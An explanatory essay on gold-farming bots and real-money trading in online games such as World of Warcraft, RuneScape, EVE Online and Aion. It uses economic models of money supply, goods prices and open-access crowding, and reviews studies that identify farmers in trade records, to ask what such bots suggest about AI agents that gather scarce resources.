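# Gold-farming bots, in-game inflation, and what they suggest about AI agents that gather scarce resources

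## What gold farming is and how automated farming works

Gold farming means gathering goods or currency that exist only inside an online game, such as gold, coins or credits, and selling them to other players for real money. Some gold farmers play the game themselves for a living. Others run bots, which are game accounts that software plays, usually by following a fixed script. Cash sales between players go back to the 1980s, and by the mid-2000s farming was an industry centred in China. It continues today, although most game companies forbid it and can ban accounts that break their rules.

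Automated harvesters have thus worked alongside people for many years in markets with real buyers. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. The history of automated harvesters is some evidence of what would happen if many AI agents gathered scarce resources in one place, though it is uncertain how strong that evidence is. How far the comparison holds depends on some details of game economies that are easy to get wrong, starting with where the money comes from.

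### Where coins and goods come from

The best-known game of this kind is Blizzard Entertainment's World of Warcraft, which Heeks (2008) uses to explain the genre in *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"*. A player pays a subscription of about $15 a month and creates a character, who travels through a world shared with other players' characters. The character carries out tasks, called quests, and fights game-controlled monsters. A dead monster drops "loot": coins, and sometimes a sword or a piece of armour. With each success the character gains strength, measured in levels.

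When a monster dies, the game creates new coins as loot. A rule that creates currency this way is called a faucet. Gathering produces goods but no coins. A character who mines ore or picks herbs has to sell them for coins that another player already has. In World of Warcraft, most such sales go through the auction house, a central market where players list items for strangers to buy. RuneScape, from the British company Jagex, has a similar trade in the timber, ore and herbs that players use up while training their characters' skills.

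The game also removes coins. Fighting wears out equipment, and the game deletes the money a player pays for repairs. It deletes the auction house's cut of each sale too. Rules that destroy currency or goods are called sinks. The money stock is all the currency that players and bots hold at a given time, and it grows whenever the faucets create more currency than the sinks destroy.

Suppose a character takes 10 coins from monsters, sells ore to another player for 10 more, loses half a coin to the auction house and spends 3 on repairs. The character is 16.5 coins richer, but the game's money supply has grown by only 6.5, because the 10 coins for the ore came from another player. Both activities earn the character gold, but only taking it from monsters creates new coins. This difference matters because new coins affect prices in general, while extra ore affects the price of ore.

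Game companies watch these flows. In November 2026, a few hundred players of a new version of World of Warcraft found a way to collect valuable loot repeatedly, and some earned more than 100 gold an hour. According to GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard swings ban hammer at World of Warcraft*, Blizzard fixed the fault, began removing the gold and said it was monitoring the economy so that "gold sources and costs are well balanced".

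### One order of gold, from account to buyer

Players who want more coins than they have time to earn can buy them outside the game. This is called real-money trading, which means buying or selling in-game currency, goods or accounts for real money, usually against the rules. In *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy*, a study for the World Bank's infoDev programme, Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist (2011) follow a $100 order of World of Warcraft gold through the whole supply chain. The buyer is fictional, and the sums are estimates from a survey and from interviews with people in the trade.

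The gold comes from a small studio in suburban Changsha, China, which the owner of an internet café set up in 2008. Its ten employees usually play for more than 60 hours a week. The studio gets its accounts much as any customer does, by buying the game and paying the monthly fee. Some farms also buy cheaper accounts that hackers have stolen from other players, but these tend not to last as long. Farms treat replacing closed accounts as a normal cost of business, but this studio's costs have jumped because Blizzard has just closed a large number of its accounts.

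Heeks describes a division of labour among farmers' characters. Hunters kill monsters, keep the coins and sell the loot, while gatherers mine or cut wood and sell what they collect to other players. Bankers store the proceeds and carry them around the game world, and dealers hand them to customers. The term "gold farmer" therefore covers both people who draw new coins from a faucet and people who earn existing coins by supplying goods. Efficiency matters a lot to both, and Heeks quotes an owner with 20 staff, three of whom did nothing but research the fastest methods.

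A bot farm uses programs instead of people at this stage and leaves the rest of the chain mostly unchanged. Each computer in the farm runs several copies of the game, and a program controls each copy. The program repeats one profitable routine, such as killing the same monsters or mining the same veins of ore, for as long as the owner leaves it on. Staff watch the machines and step in when something interrupts the routine. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist estimate that a bot farm needs perhaps a tenth of the staff of a manual one, and they put wages at 33% of revenue in manual farms and 3% in bot farms. The 3% looks like the 33% divided by ten rather than a separate measurement. Bots at the time could not do "power-levelling", in which a customer hands over a character for someone else to strengthen, so people did all of that work.

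The Changsha studio does not deal with players directly. It sells to a retailer with close to 500 employees, many of them university graduates, who answer customers in English 24 hours a day. When the American buyer pays $100 through PayPal, the retailer has no gold in stock for his server, the separate copy of the game world on which he plays. It posts a request on a Chinese-language site for suppliers and offers $68. The studio's owner logs in and transfers the gold to the retailer, which sends it to the buyer through the in-game mail. Of the $100, PayPal keeps $2, the retailer $30 and the studio $45, and the worker who harvested the gold gets about $23. The buyer spends the gold on repairs and on potions that help him progress, so at least part of it goes straight into a sink.

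In some orders, a wholesaler buys from the farm and sells to the retailer, taking 5–10% of the final price. Wholesalers buy when gold is cheap and hold stock to cover swings in demand. The farm still gets the largest share, but its margins are thin because anyone can start farming in an internet café with rented computers. Retailing is a better business but harder to enter, since it requires language skills, a way to receive foreign payments and a marketing budget. An advertisement on searches for "wow gold" could cost $6–8 per click, so retailers often lost money on a customer's first order and relied on later orders for profit.

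One industry expert told Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist that bot farms produced 50% of the currency that retailers sold and manual farms 30%, while hackers stole the remaining 20% from other players. This single estimate is about fifteen years old and covers the whole trade rather than any particular game, but it fits other industry reports of the time, which described most farms as bot farms. Some retailers advertised gold from "ethical" manual farms, but buyers could not check this because gold farmed by bots is identical to any other gold.

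### Why players buy and companies object

The fictional buyer is 34, with a good income and a demanding job. His friends in the game have advanced while he was at work, and only characters of roughly equal level can usefully play together. He also finds much of the work of earning gold dull. Buying gold lets someone like him spend money instead of time he doesn't have. Surveys from Korea, China and the West between 2005 and 2009 found that 22–25% of players bought something this way in a year. A former chief executive of Jagex said that as many as half of active RuneScape players had bought gold, according to Reason's *Venezuelan Victims of Socialism Are Using RuneScape To Make Money* (2026).

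Companies forbid the trade for several reasons, some stronger than others. One is fairness. If money buys power, possessions no longer show what a player has achieved. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist regard this objection as somewhat moot, since many companies have begun to sell currency and goods themselves. The objections about harm to third parties hold up better. Professional farmers can be so efficient that they practically monopolise the most valuable resources. Bots are poor companions for people who play partly to socialise, and sellers' advertisements clog the chat. The trade also involves crime. In *Thoughts on WoW Token in Wrath Classic*, a post to players, Blizzard listed compromised accounts, credit card fraud and scams, along with bots, as parts of the black market behind gold sales.

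The usual penalty is closure of the account, but a business that budgets for new accounts treats this more as an expense than a deterrent. South Korea went further with a 2007 amendment to its games law, which made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to trade goods obtained with bots or by other "abnormal" play. The amendment did not restrict trade in goods from ordinary play. In 2009 the country's Supreme Court acquitted two currency dealers because nobody had shown that their stock came from abnormal play.

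### From eBay to China and Venezuela

Heeks traces the first cash payments between players to 1987, in text-based games on networked mainframes. The trade took off with Ultima Online, which opened in 1997, and the auction site eBay, where players were bidding real money for one another's virtual belongings by about 1999. At first the sellers were hobbyists. Then intermediaries such as the American firm IGE began buying from players and reselling at a profit. In 2001 and 2002, traders in the United States started hiring cheaper labour in Mexico and East Asia. At about the same time, Korean café owners were turning their premises into farms to serve local players. Heeks thinks the number of farms probably grew from dozens to thousands in the few years after late 2003, with most of them in China.

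Nobody has measured the trade well. Heeks's best guess was $500 million a year, with a range of $200 million to more than $1 billion, and about 400,000 workers, 80–85% of them in China. He acknowledged that he based the Chinese share on little more than where press reports came from. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist used player surveys instead and estimated $3.0 billion for 2009, including power-levelling, and roughly 100,000 full-time workers.

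However, their total contains an arithmetic error. For Europe, North America and Japan, they list 30 million players, 22% of whom buy, and $369 of spending per buyer, which multiply to about $2.4 billion. They report $578 million, which matches the $87.50 per buyer they assume for developing countries. Using the $369 figure brings their overall total to about $4.9 billion and the number of workers they derive from it to about 170,000. Because the inputs are so rough, the safest conclusion is that the trade was worth billions of dollars at the end of the 2000s and involved, at most, workers in the low hundreds of thousands.

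Of eleven Chinese gold-farm workers who told Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist what they earned, eight made between 4 and 10 yuan an hour ($0.60–1.50), less than Beijing's part-time minimum of 11. Farms often also provided food and a bed. The sample is tiny, and the researchers recruited the workers through the retailers' own channels.

Another group of human farmers appeared in Venezuela in the late 2010s. Hyperinflation had wiped out wages there, and Old School RuneScape, a revival of the 2007 version of the game, ran on old computers and slow connections. According to Reason magazine, tens of thousands of Venezuelans have played it for work over the past decade. One player's salary had fallen below $4 a month. Another, a systems engineer, got job offers of $40 to $50 a month but earned far more by defeating difficult monsters for paying customers. A former farmer told Kotaku Australia that friends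 went without food on any day they did not play.

The simplest method was to kill green dragons. The American Foreign Policy Council valued an hour of this at 500,000 coins or more, when a million coins sold for about a dollar. At 50 cents an hour, earning the $300 a month that Reason gives for some players would take 600 hours, so the better-paid players must have found work that paid more. Other players resented the crowds at the dragons, and one wrote a popular guide to hunting the farmers down. Much of what farmers took from the dragons was hides and bones, and Reason describes Venezuelans flooding the market with whatever had become expensive. Selling more of these goods would tend to lower their prices, though the Council repeats the common charge that farmers push prices up.

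### The trade in 2026

People still farm gold by hand alongside the bots. For *Pay-to-Win Power*, Zheng (2026) interviewed four Chinese people who work in the trade around World of Warcraft Classic, a re-release of the early game. One owns a studio with five employees, who bring their own laptops. Large trading companies still act as middlemen, passing orders from their websites to whichever solo farmer offers the best rate. A studio employee reported earning $480–950 a month, and the owner and a solo farmer about $1,300 each. The three who farm all regard bots as harmful competitors, because bots run without breaks and the extra supply lowers the real-money price of gold. All three routinely report suspected bots to the game company, though their own work also breaks its rules.

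Players also still buy gold. Blizzard announced World of Warcraft: Forever, a new take on the classic game, in September 2026, and its designer Josh Greenfield admitted that the company had been too lenient with gold buyers, as Berlik (2026) reported in *Blizzard ostrzega graczy WoW*. On October 2 Blizzard said that it had acted against bots in the test version and against people who had bought gold there. Anyone who generates, sells, buys or receives illicit gold risks losing the gold or the account, according to a Blizzard statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard warns WoW Forever players that its stance on real-money trading is "crystal clear"*. Within a week Blizzard warned buyers again, this time mentioning permanent bans, according to Williams and Whitelock (2026) in *Engaging in RMT is not worth putting your account at risk*. By October 14 the company was restricting trade, mail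 and auctions for suspected accounts while it investigated. All of this concerned a test version whose characters and gold Blizzard would not carry over to the full release in November. GamesRadar+'s *World of Warcraft: Forever aims to "aggressively shut down the flow of suspicious gold"* notes that people were paying real money for the gold anyway.

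## What economic theory predicts about money, goods and crowding

Players often blame bots for inflation, a general rise in prices. Economic theory supports this mainly for bots that collect newly created coins. Bots that mine ore or pick herbs should make those goods cheaper. Both kinds of bot also crowd the places where they work, which lowers other harvesters' earnings there even if prices stay the same. A single bot farm can have all these effects at once, so it helps to work out each one separately. The examples below use invented games and round numbers.

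### How bots can raise prices

For any given day, the effect of faucets and sinks on the money stock is:

change in money stock = coins from faucets − coins removed by sinks

Suppose 2,000 players each take 500 coins a day from monsters, so the faucets create 1 million coins a day. Suppose also that the sinks remove 1% of the money stock each day. When the stock is 50 million coins, the sinks remove only 500,000 a day, so the stock grows. It stops growing at 100 million, when the sinks remove as many coins as the faucets create.

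Then 200 bots arrive, running day and night and making 5,000 coins each per day, which adds another million coins a day. The bots are 9% of the accounts but create half of the new coins. The stock now grows toward 200 million, the level at which 1% of it equals the 2 million coins created each day. The remaining gap shrinks by 1% a day, so after t days it is 100 million × 0.99^t. The stock gets halfway, to 150 million, in about 69 days and reaches about 197 million after a year. If the game company then removed every bot but let players keep the coins they had bought, the stock would fall as slowly as it had risen.

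Economists relate the amount of money to prices with the equation MV = PY. *Virtual Economies and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (Pahta, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, applies it to Old School RuneScape. M is the money stock, and V is velocity, the number of times a day that players spend the average coin on goods. P is the price level, roughly the average price of a good, and Y is output, the quantity of goods that players buy in a day. Both sides equal total spending per day. If players spend each of the 100 million coins once every two days, V is 0.5 and they spend 50 million coins a day. If that buys 5 million items, the average price is 10 coins. If the money stock is 200 million coins and V and Y stay the same, players spend 100 million coins a day on the same 5 million items, and the average price is 20 coins.

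The equation is true by definition, because V is total spending divided by the money stock. The prediction that prices will double depends on the assumption that V and Y stay fixed, which can be badly wrong.

EVE Online, a space game in which players mine asteroids and build ships, is a good example because its developer, CCP Games, publishes economic data every month. According to the blog post *EVE Online's December 2025 Monthly Economic Report* (2026), the game's money stock grew by 7.3% in the last quarter of 2025, but its mineral price index was still falling in December. In February, velocity fell too, along with the prices of minerals, ships and ship modules, according to EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026). In March, the faucets created 17% more currency, but all the price indexes still fell, according to that month's report.

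Some of the drop in velocity may come from how CCP counts money. *EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For February 2026* (2026), another post on the same blog, explains that when players quit, their coins stay in the official money stock until their accounts have been inactive for 90 days. Nobody is spending those coins, so they lower the measured velocity. Unsold coins in a bot's account also lower it. They join the money stock when the bot kills a monster, but they don't affect prices until someone spends them.

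The example also assumed that the sinks take a constant share of the money stock. A percentage cut of auction sales does roughly this: with 50 million coins of sales a day, a 2% cut removes 1 million, and the amount doubles when spending doubles. But if the company sets repair fees at a fixed number of coins, they don't rise with other prices. If every sink worked like this and together they removed 1 million coins a day, the stock would stay at 100 million with players alone. With the bots, it would grow by 1 million coins a day without limit, reaching 200 million after 100 days and 465 million after a year. The growth rate would fall from 1% a day to about 0.2% over that year, but prices would keep rising.

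Even a sink that grows with the stock may work slowly. In EVE Online, coins also leave the economy with players who quit. According to the December blog post, the net loss from players leaving and returning was 12.3% of the starting money stock in 2025 and has averaged 24.2% a year since 2017, leaving out 2023. A drain of 12.3% a year, with no other sinks, would take more than five years to do what the 1% daily sink does in 69 days. Players in such a game would see prices rise for years and could reasonably think the rise would never stop.

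The inflation that coin-making bots cause may hold them back. Monsters drop the same number of coins after prices double, but each coin buys half as much. If the real-money price of coins also halves, the bot owner earns half as many dollars for the same work, while accounts and electricity cost the same as before. Some of the 200 bots would then stop being profitable, and the money stock would settle below 200 million.

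### When inflation would happen anyway

One objection is that faucets cause inflation with or without bots. The game company's rules create the coins that monsters drop, whether a bot or an ordinary player collects them. *Measuring Inflation within Virtual Economies using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Stephens and Exton, 2021) calls such rules "effectively printing money" and blames them for rampant inflation in online games. It cites Asheron's Call, an early online game whose currency lost so much value that players used shards as money instead. It also cites Gaia Online, whose developers offered to give $250 to charity if players discarded 15 trillion gold. The paper does not mention bots in either case.

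The objection is right about games where faucets already create more coins than sinks remove. Suppose players create 1 million coins a day and fixed sinks remove 800,000. The money stock grows by 200,000 a day without bots. The 200 bots raise that growth to 1.2 million a day, so banning them would greatly slow inflation but not end it. The objection is also right, for practical purposes, when bots create only a small share of the new coins. In the game with the 1% sink, ten bots instead of 200 would raise the money stock from 100 million to 105 million, and prices by 5%.

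It is much weaker when the game was stable before the bots came. With 200 bots and a 1% sink, prices double because the bots arrived, even though the faucet made this possible. A company that sets its faucets for people who play a couple of hours a day hasn't planned for accounts that never log off. It could have prevented the rise with larger sinks, but ordinary players would have had to pay them too.

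Scholten, Cowling and colleagues (2019), in *Unconventional Exchange*, list three causes of hyperinflation in games: badly set rules for adding and removing currency or items, bugs that let players duplicate things, and outside factors such as gold farming. They write that all three increase the currency in circulation. But gold farming does so only when farmers draw on a faucet (a source of new currency in the game), not when they sell herbs or ore to other players.

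### How bots can make goods cheaper

Suppose human miners sell 1,000 pieces of ore a day at 10 coins each, and bots start selling another 1,000. How far the price falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is minus one, players buy about 1% more ore when the price falls 1%, so total spending on ore stays at 10,000 coins a day. With twice as much ore for sale, the price halves to 5 coins.

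Other elasticities give different results. At minus 0.5, buyers have little use for extra ore and the price drops to 2.50. At minus 2, buyers purchase much more ore as it gets cheaper, and the price falls only to about 7. These figures assume the human miners keep working as before. Some would probably stop mining at the lower price, so total supply would less than double and the price would fall less.

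The bots have not created any coins. Players still spend 10,000 coins a day on ore, but the human miners now get 5,000 of them and the bot owner gets the other 5,000. The owner sells those coins for real money, so 5,000 coins a day of spending power moves from the human miners to the people who buy the coins.

This transfer can raise the price of things that bots cannot supply. Suppose one rare sword comes up for auction each week. The richest bidder has 1,000 coins and the next richest has 800, so the sword sells for just over 800. Then a third player, who had almost nothing, buys 1,500 farmed coins and wins the sword for just over 1,000, when the bidder with 1,000 drops out. The sword costs about 25% more, although the money stock is the same. The miners have less to spend, so whatever they used to buy should get cheaper. If the miners used to save most of their coins and the gold buyers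 spend theirs at once, velocity also rises, which can cause some general inflation without any new coins.

Two players could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same bots, depending on whether they mostly buy ore or rare swords. If coin-making bots doubled the money stock and mining bots doubled the supply of ore, most prices would double but ore would stay at 10 coins, so anyone watching only the ore price would conclude that the bots had no effect.

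A price index, which tracks the combined price of many goods, helps with this only if it includes the right goods. Scholten and colleagues, who collected prices for 3,467 items in Old School RuneScape over 180 days in 2018, point out that adding up all prices gives the cost of buying one of everything, which players don't do. They suggest separate indexes for cheap and expensive goods, plus one for the 100 most-traded items. Just 20 of those 100 items accounted for 69.7% of the volume. If bots gather many of the goods that players buy most often, an index weighted by volume could fall while rare equipment becomes more expensive.

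EVE Online's figures fit this part of the theory fairly well. In the year to February 2026, mineral prices fell by about 52%, ship prices by 21% and module prices by 13%. The blogger attributes the cheaper ships and modules to more mining. CCP reported that the value of mining fell in February, but the quantity mined may still have risen, since value is quantity times price. In April, EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* recorded lower mining value and more destruction, including two large battles. Mineral prices rose by 9% in a month, even though the faucets had dropped back to about their February level. These figures are not evidence about bots, because they do not separate bots from other players. They do suggest that the price of a harvested good can depend more on how much of it players mine and use than on how many coins the game creates.

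Gathering can become a faucet under the common rule that players can sell goods to the game itself. The Mises Institute, an American free-market think tank, includes sales to computer-controlled buyers in its list of faucets in the game Diablo 3, because the game pays for the goods with new money. Suppose a computer-run shop buys any amount of ore at 4 coins apiece. The market price cannot fall below 4, since miners would sell to the shop instead. If bots tripled the original supply to 3,000 pieces, players spending 10,000 coins a day would buy 2,500 of them at that price. The other 500 would go to the shop, which would create 2,000 new coins a day. Any further ore would add to the money stock instead of lowering the price.

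### A simulated market of learning agents

Stephens and Exton tried to measure inflation in a game before its release by having software agents play it. They built a small online game in which the agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually favouring the ones that earned rewards. Half of the agents used earlier versions of what they had learned, which made training more stable. In training, each agent started with 100 gold and no weapons.

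Some agents were craftsmen. They posted requests for wood, metal, gems and dragon scales, chose how much to offer, made weapons from what they received and set the prices in their shops. Their reward depended on the percentage profit from each sale. The rest were adventurers, who could take up to five requests at a time and fought monsters in four areas for the materials. They bought weapons to beat stronger monsters. Their reward depended on how much money they earned, and they lost 5 gold when they lost a battle. After training, Stephens and Exton ran the game again and recorded the price of each weapon sold.

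Stephens and Exton chart the prices of two weapons, the Beginner sword and the Advanced sword. Both prices trended upward, rising between the 5th and 10th hours of simulated time and then dipping. Stephens and Exton interpret this as a possible rise in adventurers' demand that then eased somewhat. The experiment shows that learning agents can run a working market in which prices move, but it is weak evidence about inflation. Two sword prices are not a general price level, and without a record of the money stock there is no way to tell whether extra coins or something else raised them.

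The experiment had no obvious source of extra coins. Stephens and Exton list only materials as loot from each monster. Existing gold changes hands when a craftsman buys those materials or an adventurer buys a sword, and each defeat removes 5 gold from the economy. The higher prices may have come from stronger demand, faster spending or the way the craftsmen learned to set prices. The experiment also had no bots and no comparison run with a different number of harvesters, so it cannot show the effect of adding harvesters.

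In the paper, Stephens and Exton sometimes confuse the effects of money and goods. They say that an endless supply of monsters could cause hyperinflation by making the cost of resources plummet, but that would be the opposite of inflation for those goods. Their remedy, making adventurers discard any materials that nobody had requested, limits the supply of goods but not the supply of coins. In a follow-up, *Advances in Measuring Inflation Within Virtual Economies Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they had agents learn from recordings of human players and showed how designers could use the tool to adjust a game's settings. A direct test of the claim about bots would run the same game with and without extra coin-collecting agents and track both the money stock and a wide range of prices.

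### How crowding drives people out

Bots can also make people worse off without changing any price, by getting to the resource first. The classic analysis of this problem, by the Canadian economist Howard Scott Gordon, is about fishing. According to Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, Gordon did fieldwork on Prince Edward Island in 1951 and found that the lobster catch had not grown for years, although the number of fishermen and traps had risen substantially. The extra effort was wasted, and the fishermen were poor. Gordon explained why in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) and argued that the same problem arises with other resources. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) write that Gordon and the economist Anthony Scott usually get the credit for first stating the conventional theory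 of the commons.

The theory applies to open-access resources, which are limited resources that anyone may harvest and that each harvester leaves scarcer for the rest. In a simple example, a field has room for 10,000 herbs, each worth one coin, and a harvester can pick 1% of the standing herbs in an hour. Herbs spread from other herbs, so growth is slow when the field is nearly bare. It is also slow when the field is nearly full. When x herbs are standing, x × (1 − x/10,000) new ones grow each hour.

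The field is in balance when growth equals picking. For n harvesters, this happens at 10,000 − 100n standing herbs, and together they pick 100n − n² an hour. Lindroos, in *One-player game*, a set of lecture slides, derives a catch of the same form for a fishery. Each harvester gets 100 − n coins an hour. If each also costs 20 coins an hour to run, the totals are:

| Harvesters | Coins per harvester | Total coins | Total cost | Surplus |
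|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |

The surplus is largest at 40 harvesters, but each of them collects 60 coins an hour and costs 20 to run, and that profit attracts more harvesters. The 41st collects 59 coins and makes a profit of 39. Each of the other 40 loses one coin, so the total harvest grows by only 19, less than the 20 that the new harvester costs to run. Its owner has no reason to care about the 40 coins the others lose, so new harvesters keep arriving until there are 80. Each then only covers its cost, and together they collect no more than 20 harvesters would.

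A person who needs 50 coins an hour to make the work worthwhile breaks even with 50 harvesters in the field and leaves when there are 51. Bots that cost 20 coins an hour keep arriving after that, until the field has 80 bots and no people. Cheaper bots would make the field even less productive. If a bot cost 5 coins an hour, entry would continue to 95 bots, which together would collect 475 coins an hour, the same as five harvesters alone in the field. This assumes that herbs stay at one coin each. If a bigger harvest lowered the price, people would leave sooner.

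The outcome also depends on who owns the bots. An owner who controlled the whole field would stop at 40, because any coins a new bot took from the others would be that owner's loss. If two owners shared the field and each chose the most profitable number of bots given the other's number, they would run about 53 in total. Ten owners would run about 73. The worst outcome therefore comes from many separate owners or free entry, not from a large number of bots alone. Even a single owner would need some way to keep others out, since 60 coins an hour would attract anyone with a bot.

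Bishop and a co-author objected that economists had misunderstood common property by treating any shared resource as a free-for-all. They argued that institutions based on common property have managed natural resources usefully for a very long time. A village with rules about who may graze animals, and how many, does not have to end up like the herb field. Gordon's result therefore applies when access is open, or when rules exist but nobody can enforce them. A game company can limit access, but banning bots does not do so if their owners can open new accounts.

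The herb field differs from Gordon's own model in one respect. According to Parent and colleagues, Gordon assumed that the total catch keeps rising as more people fish, but by less with each additional person. The curve that rises and then falls came from the biologist Milner Schaefer in 1957. Gordon's version better fits games in which a picked herb reappears after a fixed delay, however many others are standing. In those games, the number of missing herbs equals the hourly harvest times the delay in hours, so the remaining stock falls in a straight line as the harvest rises, as it does in Gordon's model.

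If the field of 10,000 herbs works like this, with a delay of five hours, n harvesters collect 100n/(1 + 0.05n) coins an hour in total. With free entry, harvesters still keep joining until there are 80 and no surplus is left, but the surplus is now largest, at about 611 coins an hour, with about 25 harvesters. People who need 50 coins an hour give up once there are more than 20 harvesters, instead of more than 50. The total harvest never falls as more bots arrive, so a company that looked only at the total would not notice a problem.

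A game company can reduce crowding by making resources reappear faster, but if those resources are monsters that drop coins, this also adds coins to the game faster. Stephens and Exton describe how Ultima Online limited the rate at which new animals appeared, and how players wiped them out almost immediately, partly for fun. They say that later games, including World of Warcraft, dropped such limits and relied on sinks to deal with the consequences. But some later games still had crowding, and Old School RuneScape players complained about the crowds of Venezuelan farmers at the green dragons. Where monsters are limited and players would have killed all of them anyway, bots create no extra coins but take coins that would have gone to people, who lose income even if prices don't change.

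## What game records and player accounts show

A game's servers record every sale, so researchers could check these predictions against real trade, but game companies rarely share their records. As a result, Drachen, Riley and colleagues (2016) write in *Going Out of Business*, a study of the online game Glitch, much public knowledge of game economies is limited and sometimes anecdotal. A few researchers have had access, mostly to games from Sony and the Korean company NCSOFT. Their work shows fairly well how farmed money moves between players, but provides much less evidence of how farming affects prices.

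### Money and prices in EverQuest II

In 2009 the economist Edward Castronova, the communication researcher Dmitri Williams and colleagues published the first estimate of output and inflation for an online game. Sony gave them records of 314 million transactions from EverQuest II, a fantasy game, according to USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?* They measured output much as governments measure gross domestic product, by adding up the value of the final goods that players sold, such as bread, armour, leather and herbs. They converted the total into dollars at the prices that game currency fetched on eBay and similar markets. Output on one server was between $11 and $14 a month per registered player.

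This method misses whatever players make and then use themselves, which Williams thought was a large part of production. Bots sell nearly everything they gather, so if they replaced players who used their own herbs, measured output would rise even if the total harvest stayed the same.

On one server, prices rose more than 50% in five months, a pace that would raise them by about 165% in a year. The researchers attributed this to changes in population and an influx of money. In an undergraduate thesis, *Macroeconomic Conceptualization in EVE Online*, Rempel (2020) adds that prices in the study moved in the same direction as the money supply, while a growing population pushed them down. Both results fit the theory, since new players bring extra goods to market as well as coins.

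This evidence doesn't show that farming caused money and prices to rise together. The totals don't distinguish coins collected by bots from coins collected by players, and more generous quests could have had the same effect. To attribute the rise to farming, the researchers would have needed to know which accounts belonged to farmers and how much of the new money those accounts had collected.

The link between money and prices also varies from game to game. Rempel repeated the test on EVE Online with data from 2012 to March 2020. A 1% increase in the money supply was associated with about 1.25% more output at current prices and 0.19% lower prices, which together imply about 1.4% more goods. Rempel attributes this to the developer's regular expansions, which make players more productive, so the supply of goods grows faster than the supply of money.

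*Inflation of Virtual Currencies* (Skuhrovec, 2009), a thesis on World of Warcraft, concludes that real-money trading strongly influences the game's price level. It attributes long-run inflation to the exchange rate between the euro and the Chinese yuan and to Blizzard's updates. Chinese farms had their costs in yuan, while European customers paid in euros, so the exchange rate affected how much gold a customer could get for the same money. The exchange rate is a good thing to test because events in the game cannot affect it. But exchange rates and game prices can both drift in one direction for years for unrelated reasons. Even a real link would not show whether farmers were adding new coins or moving existing ones to people who spent them faster.

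Heeks, by contrast, held that real-money trading does not contribute to long-term inflation. The Nosy Gamer (2015), a blog, disputes this, citing Diablo 3, where professional farmers added millions of gold an hour and hyperinflation followed. The game also had a broken money sink at the time, so the case cannot show how much of the inflation the farmers caused. The blog also cites the fall in game currencies' value against the dollar, but this can happen simply because more people are selling gold, even if prices inside the game do not rise.

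### Finding farmers in trade records

Other researchers tried to identify the farmers themselves. In *What Can Free Money Tell Us on the Virtual Black Market?* (2011), Woo, Kwon and colleagues used a month of 2010 trade logs from one of the 41 servers of Aion, a fantasy game with 3.4 million subscribers. They looked for characters who gave money away, because a buyer of farmed gold has already paid outside the game and need not give goods in return.

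These one-way transfers involved 9.7% of the 29,612 characters in the trade records and made up 1.9% of the trading links, but they accounted for 62.2% of the money that changed hands, or $62,526 out of $100,593 at the currency's real-money price. The two largest clusters contained 2,205 characters. About 240 only gave money, about 1,900 only received it, and most of the remaining 60 or so collected from a few characters and paid out to many. Woo and colleagues interpret these groups as gold producers, buyers and brokers, respectively. The brokers hide the producers, whose characters take a long time to build up and are expensive to lose.

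Woo and colleagues estimated that 93.4% of the free money was probably connected with real-money trading, which would be 58% of all the money traded on the server. This probably makes the trade look bigger than it was, because a coin that goes from a producer to a broker and then to a buyer counts twice. Buyers may have received closer to half of that sum. A guild, which is a standing team of players, could also produce a similar pattern by collecting money from some members and giving it to others. The researchers had not yet compared their suspects with Aion's list of banned accounts.

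We also cannot infer from the 58% how much new money farmers created, because producers may have earned their coins from other players. Woo and colleagues write in their introduction that farming creates "hyper-inflationary pressure", but they did not measure prices.

Chun, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Unveiling a socio-economic system in a virtual world*, started instead with Aion's richest players, using three months of records on 94,870 people. Many of the rich had reached the highest level and either socialized a lot in the game or played extremely long hours without socializing. A few were at low levels, earned a lot and hardly spoke to anyone. Chun and colleagues linked real-money trading to rich players who were at low levels, played far more than others or kept to themselves. Rich players involved in real-money trading were associated with more than half of all the money traded.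 *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (2022) cites this as half of rich players' trades, which is a different claim. Chun and colleagues' result is close to the 58% from the earlier study, but the two studies are not fully independent, since they cover the same game and share an author, Huy Kang Kim.

Kim also worked on the most detailed of these studies, whose lead author was an NCSOFT employee. In *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2018) examined about 6 million trades by more than 200,000 players of Lineage, one of the oldest Korean online games, between April 2015 and June 2016. For the trading network, they chose the server where real-money trading looked most active. A program grouped its characters into communities that traded mostly among themselves, then sorted the communities by shape. As a check, they looked up how many members of each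 type of community NCSOFT had banned for using bots.

| Kind of community | Communities | Share of traders | Ban rate for bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One giant community | 1 | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Large stars | 19 | 37.0% | 65.6% |
| Small stars | 732 | 33.4% | 23.0% |
| Chains | 104 | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Isolated groups | 471 | 3.8% | 7.6% |

In a star, many characters trade only with a few at the centre, as farmers do with their banker. The ban rate in the large stars is good evidence that most of their members were bots. Characters in the chains bought goods to resell at a profit and hardly harvested at all. Lineage charged any character who made more than forty shop trades in a week, so a trader who reached the limit passed the whole stock to another character and got it back later. These traders held the largest share of the wealth in the game, so farming was only part of the business.

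Lee and colleagues count all the stars and chains as suppliers to the real-money market. These held 86% of the characters who traded, which seems too many to be suppliers, even if each farmer ran dozens of characters. In the small stars, 77% of members had no ban, and the ban rate in the chains was about the same as in the giant community of ordinary players. Either NCSOFT missed most of the offenders or the method wrongly flagged many innocent players, and I suspect both happened in the small stars.

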